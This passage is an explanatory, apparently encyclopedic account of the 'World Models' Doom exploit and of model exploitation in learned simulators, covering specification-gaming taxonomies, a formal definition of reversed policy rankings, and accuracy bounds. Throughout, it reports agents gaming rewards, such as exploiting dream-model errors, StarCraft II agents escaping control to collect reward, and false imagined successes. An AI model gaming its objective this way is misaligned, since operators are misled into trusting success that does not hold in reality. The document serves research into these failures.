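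The main text doesn't compare imagined with real rewards, so it doesn't measure how much exploitation remains. Training in the model did raise success in the actual game above that of the imitating policy, so the benefits outweighed any exploits. In a separate test, a person tried 16 tasks inside the model and completed 14. Hafner and colleagues still call the model far from a full copy of Minecraft. Its memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change by themselves.

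Robotics researchers now train policies in learned video models too, mostly to improve a policy that can already do part of the task. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that such policies often worked on the real robot even when the model had generated impossible events. The model's errors did harm when they influenced the training updates that mattered for the robot's real behaviour. In those cases, the policy could gradually learn to exploit the errors, and its success rate rose in the model while it fell on the robot.

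Video models can show a failed action as a success, which is an especially dangerous error. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared imagined with true outcomes for four robot policies and found that earlier models showed successful grasps where the robot had failed. According to a line fitted to the results, a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed almost 9% of the time. A new training method cut the average error in the success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. The study evaluated finished policies, but a policy trained in such a model could learn to produce these false successes.

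Most current safeguards are familiar. *Towards VLA-Dreamer* (2026) proposes short imagined rollouts and a policy that stays close to its original behaviour. *HaWMPO* (2026) scores how hallucinated an imagined sequence seems and uses the score during training. *WoVR+* (2026) trains policies entirely in imagination, but it works on one stage of a long task at a time, according to *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026). WoVR, the predecessor of WoVR+, also updates the world model together with the policy.

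Updating the model addresses a weakness in the design of the Doom experiment, where M learned from a random player and stayed fixed as C's play changed. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a fixed simulator fails most often in states that a changed policy visits, and describes a robot system that feeds the new policy's rollouts back into the model. cybertronai tried such a loop in the toy game and found no benefit, because random play already covered the states that mattered. In Take Cover, where random play rarely lasted long, new recordings would probably have helped more.

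## How the case is defined and classified

AI safety researchers cite the Doom exploit as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies the literal specification of a task without achieving the intended outcome. Researchers who study world models usually call it model exploitation, meaning that a policy does well in an imperfect model but badly in reality, and this name suggests a different fix.

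### The exploit as an example

In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced a master list of cases gathered from several shorter lists. She calls specification gaming a somewhat vague category, but limits it to behaviour that is clearly a hack and not just a poor solution.

The list's entry on Doom is a quotation from Ha and Schmidhuber about the monsters that never shoot. It includes their remark that the agent extinguishes fireballs "as if it has superpowers". It leaves out their statement that this happened in initial experiments, and it gives no scores or temperatures. The list credits Ha for the entry, so he may have submitted it.

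The phrase "hacking the Matrix to gain superpowers" comes from a reader's comment on the list, not from the entry. It refers to the film *The Matrix*, in which people unknowingly live in a simulation. The film's hero learns this and then bends the rules on purpose, but C is only a weighted sum and cannot represent the difference between the dream and the game.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), including Krakovna, retell the case in *AI Finds A Way* as one of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour. They treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms and sort the cases by what was wrong. In some cases the reward was flawed, as in a boat race where the agent circled a lagoon to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing. In others, the reward was reasonable but the environment had a weakness. These include Doom and a hide-and-seek game where agents used a quirk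 of the physics engine to surf on boxes.

Their account quotes the original description at length but leaves out the temperature experiments and all the scores. Readers don't learn that other controllers trained in the dream beat the previous best score in the real game, so the anecdote makes training in a dream look less successful than it was.

### Was the specification wrong?

Whether the Doom exploit is specification gaming depends on what counts as the specification. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) count the choice of training environment as part of it, along with the reward. They discuss a simulated robot that was supposed to walk but hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. In their view, the designer had misspecified the task by making false assumptions about the simulator's physics. Such assumptions often concern details the designer never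 considered.

In Doom, the false assumption was that the dream's monsters would shoot no matter what the player did. CMA-ES's actual task was to find a controller that survives in the dream. The adversarial policy survived there, but the resulting agent could not play Doom. Dharna and colleagues describe the case in much the same way, though they classify it under weak environments.

On a narrower reading, the specification is only the reward, and the reward was correct. Ha and Schmidhuber wanted the agent to survive, and they rewarded it for surviving. The error was in the transition model, the part of an environment that determines which state follows a given state and action.

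*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes a similar distinction. Each of its test environments has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer wants. The paper calls a problem one of specification if the agent's reward differs from this function, and one of robustness if the two agree and the agent still fails. One robustness problem is distributional shift, a change in conditions between training and use. By this test, Doom looks like a robustness problem, because the reward and the goal both count steps survived, and the conditions changed when C moved from the dream to the game.

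Transition errors and broken scores aren't completely separate here, because the score in the dream also depends on M's estimate of whether the agent has died. A controller that exploited errors only in this estimate could stand among the fireballs and keep collecting points. That is still a transition error if "dead" is treated as a state of the game, but a programmer might reasonably call it a broken score.

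Under the broad reading, a fix could change any part of the training setup, including the reward. If the agent had earned points for dodging fireballs instead of surviving, preventing the monsters from firing would have earned it nothing. But CMA-ES might then have found movements that made M produce many harmless fireballs. Under the narrow reading, the fix is more likely to be improving M or relying on it less, with the reward left alone. Ha and Schmidhuber raised the temperature, which changed the dream without changing the reward.

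Dharna and colleagues sometimes classify a case by how it was fixed. In one of their examples, agents in the strategy game StarCraft II learned to leave the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well, and the agents collected the reward. The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary rules, so Dharna and colleagues count the case as a weak environment. They would have counted it as a flawed reward if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving.

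If problems are classified by how they are repaired, the Doom exploit could be either a reward problem or an environment problem. Two cautious methods from 2020 would lead to different labels. MOPO would make it a reward problem because it lowers the reward, while MOReL would make it an environment problem because it ends the rollout. A label based on the later repair is therefore a poor guide to what went wrong. Dharna and colleagues accept that the boundary is fuzzy, because rewards and environments specify a task together.

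The facts are the same under both readings, so the dispute is mostly about the word "specification". The narrow reading is more informative about Doom because it identifies M as the faulty part. The broad reading is a useful reminder that someone chose to train the agent in M and had to check whether M was good enough.

### Exploitation as a reversed ranking

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, a paper from May 2026, finds no single origin for the term "model exploitation". Researchers used "exploit" in a similar sense in the 1990s, and wrote about "model bias" and "compounding error" in the early 2010s. The term became common after *World Models* and the 2019 paper by Janner and colleagues on short imagined rollouts. In *World Models* itself, Ha and Schmidhuber wrote of an "adversarial policy" and of a model that the controller can exploit.

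The 2026 paper defines exploitation by how the model and reality rank policies. Let J(π) be the value of a policy π, meaning the average total reward it earns, with each later step counting for less by a factor γ. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

In other words, π′ does better than π in the model even though π is better in reality. The definition doesn't involve a search algorithm, so a model can be exploitable even if no agent ever finds the two policies. Errors that leave the order of the policies unchanged don't make a model exploitable. If every controller survived exactly half as long in the dream as in Doom, the best controller in the dream would still be the best one in Doom.

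The definition is modelled on the definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), by Skalse, Howe and colleagues. In that paper, the environment stays the same and two reward functions rank outcomes differently. Its example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. If the reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. A reward that counts the attic and the bedroom is still incomplete, but it never ranks a worse result above a better one.

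For Doom, π′ would be the adversarial policy and π any policy that survives longer in the real game. The description fits because the trick worked in the dream, and Ha and Schmidhuber say that such policies fail in the real game. Proving a reversal would require both policies' scores in both environments. The random policy could serve as π, but of the four scores needed, they published only its average of 210 steps in the real game.

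Their table of five temperatures shows virtual scores falling and actual scores rising as the temperature increases to τ = 1.15, which doesn't establish other reversals. A reversal requires comparing two controllers in the same dream, and the table gives each controller's virtual score only in the dream where it was trained. In the τ = 0.10 dream, the controller trained at τ = 1.15 would probably have reached the time limit too.

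That dream is close to what the theory calls trivial, meaning that every policy has the same value. A trivial model is never exploitable, because a tie between two policies can't reverse their true order. But it is also useless for training, since the agent can learn nothing from it. The definition covers only the danger of preferring the wrong policy, so an unexploitable model isn't necessarily a good one.

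Other researchers have measured the kind of reversal that is missing for Doom. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested programs that use a world model to search for action sequences that reach a goal. One of them, the cross-entropy method, works much like CMA-ES. In each of 30 rounds, it samples 300 sequences and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost. After every round, the researchers ran the current plan in the true simulator.

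In one task, the agent had to go through a door into another room. The plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds but only 39% after 30, while the predicted cost kept falling. Tian and colleagues then compared plans that had worked with later plans that failed on the same problem. They found such pairs for 61 problems in the door task and 21 in a robot arm task. In all 82, the model predicted a lower cost for the failing plan. These cases fit the definition of a reversal, with plans in place of policies and success as the measure of real performance.

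The door task also shows that a repair to the objective can work well even when the model is at fault. Tian and colleagues traced the task's failures to a mistake in the training data, where the stored positions changed only half as much as the images showed. The search exploited this with actions that were too large. Correcting the positions and training the model further raised the success rate from 39% to 82%. Keeping the faulty model and adding a penalty to the search objective for plans whose actions don't match the movements the model predicts raised it to 76%, and the difference between the two results could be chance.

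### How general is the problem?

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves its main theorem for policies that may choose their actions at random. The theorem assumes that the set of policies contains some policy together with all small adjustments to its action probabilities. On such a set, a world model is always exploitable unless the model or reality is trivial, or all the policies rank in the same order under both.

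Two landscapes over the same map illustrate the proof. Each point on the map is a policy, and its height is the policy's value, in reality for one landscape and in the model for the other. At most points, each landscape has a direction of steepest ascent. If the two directions differ, some small step leads uphill in one landscape and downhill in the other, and the policies at the two ends of that step are a reversed pair. A region can have no reversed pairs only if the directions agree throughout it. Values are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement in a small region extends to the whole map. All policies then have the same ranking in the model as in reality.

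The theorem still holds even if we consider only the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best one, however small, or only policies that are almost deterministic. It doesn't establish how large the reversal is or whether a training algorithm will find it.

The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to C, which always picks the same action given the same inputs. A game with finitely many states has only finitely many such policies, so the set doesn't contain all small adjustments. For reward hacking, Skalse and colleagues showed that a finite set of policies always allows an unhackable reward that ranks the policies differently from the true reward, apart from a degenerate case that the 2026 paper points out. World models have no such guarantee. The 2026 paper's counterexample is a game with two states and three policies in which every possible model ranks the policies in the same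 order. Exploitation is impossible in that game, so the example doesn't show that exploitation is unavoidable on finite sets.

The same paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be recast as reward hacking. The proof keeps the real environment and constructs a second reward, which scores each action in each state by how much more often π′ takes it there than π does. π′ scores higher than π under this new reward but lower under the true one, so the pair of rewards is hackable. In Doom, the new reward would give an agent in the real game a higher score for moving like the adversarial policy.

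A reward can be hackable even when no error in a world model could lead to exploitation. Suppose an agent should press the left button but is rewarded for pressing the right one, whatever happens on the screen. A world model's errors in predicting what happens next can't be exploited, because what happens next doesn't affect the score.

The theorem gives all model exploitation a counterpart in reward hacking, but this only weakly supports the broad reading. The new reward depends only on how the two policies behave in the real environment, not on the model's predictions, so the construction would work for any two policies with different real values. Nobody gave the Doom agent such a reward, so the theorem doesn't show that the actual reward was wrong.

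### How accurate would M have to be?

Small reversals may not matter in practice. The paper therefore calls a model ε-exploitable only if reality prefers π by more than ε and the model prefers π′ by more than ε. Whether this can happen depends on two quantities. One is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that count. The other is the model's worst-case error δ. To find δ, one compares the probabilities that the model and reality assign to any set of next states, and takes the largest difference over all states and actions. If the reward per step lies between 0 and 1, the model is safe up to an effective horizon of

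H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The formula follows from a limit on how far the model can misjudge a single policy. With an effective horizon h, the policy's value in the model and its value in reality differ by at most

B = h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

A reversal of more than ε on both sides requires the errors for π and π′ to add up to more than 2ε, so at least one must exceed ε. This is impossible if B is at most ε. The safe horizon H is the value of h at which B equals ε.

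Suppose the effective horizon is Take Cover's 2,100-step limit, each step survived earns one point, and reversals of up to 210 steps are acceptable. The formula then requires δ to be at most 0.000053, so M's probabilities could be wrong by no more than about 5 in 100,000 for any state and action. In the two-curve example of the temperature setting, lowering τ to 0.10 cut the monster's chance of firing from 5% to almost zero. That is an error of about 0.05, more than 900 times the limit.

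The next table shows how quickly the safe horizon shrinks as the error grows, if the tolerated reversal is always a tenth of the horizon:

| Worst-case error per step (δ) | Safe horizon in steps | Playing time in Doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000053 | 2,100 | 60 seconds |
| 0.0001 | 1,112 | 32 seconds |
| 0.001 | 112 | 3 seconds |
| 0.01 | 12 | 0.3 seconds |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.1 seconds |

The formula is exact for the worst case, which resembles a very simple shooter. The player is either alive or dead and has two buttons. In reality, one button is safe and the other kills the player with probability δ, but in the model they are swapped. A player who trusts the model presses the deadly button at every step and loses the full amount B.

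Most cases are milder. In the paper's two small examples, which have an effective horizon of 10, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula could only rule out reversals above 8.79 and 8.52. The theory offers no guarantee for a model that fails the test, but a controller trained in that model may still work. M almost certainly missed the limit of 5 in 100,000, yet the controller trained at τ = 1.15 played the real game well.

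Doom also violates several of the theory's assumptions. The theorems cover environments with finitely many states, all fully visible to the agent, but M's memory and latent vectors take continuous values, and in the real game the agent sees only images, not the engine's internal state. The theory gives later rewards progressively less weight, whereas Take Cover counts every step equally and then stops. A single bad prediction can also determine δ, even in a state that no sensible policy reaches. Nobody could calculate δ from M's training results, because the training minimised the average error on recorded games, and that average can be low even when the error in a rare situation is very large.
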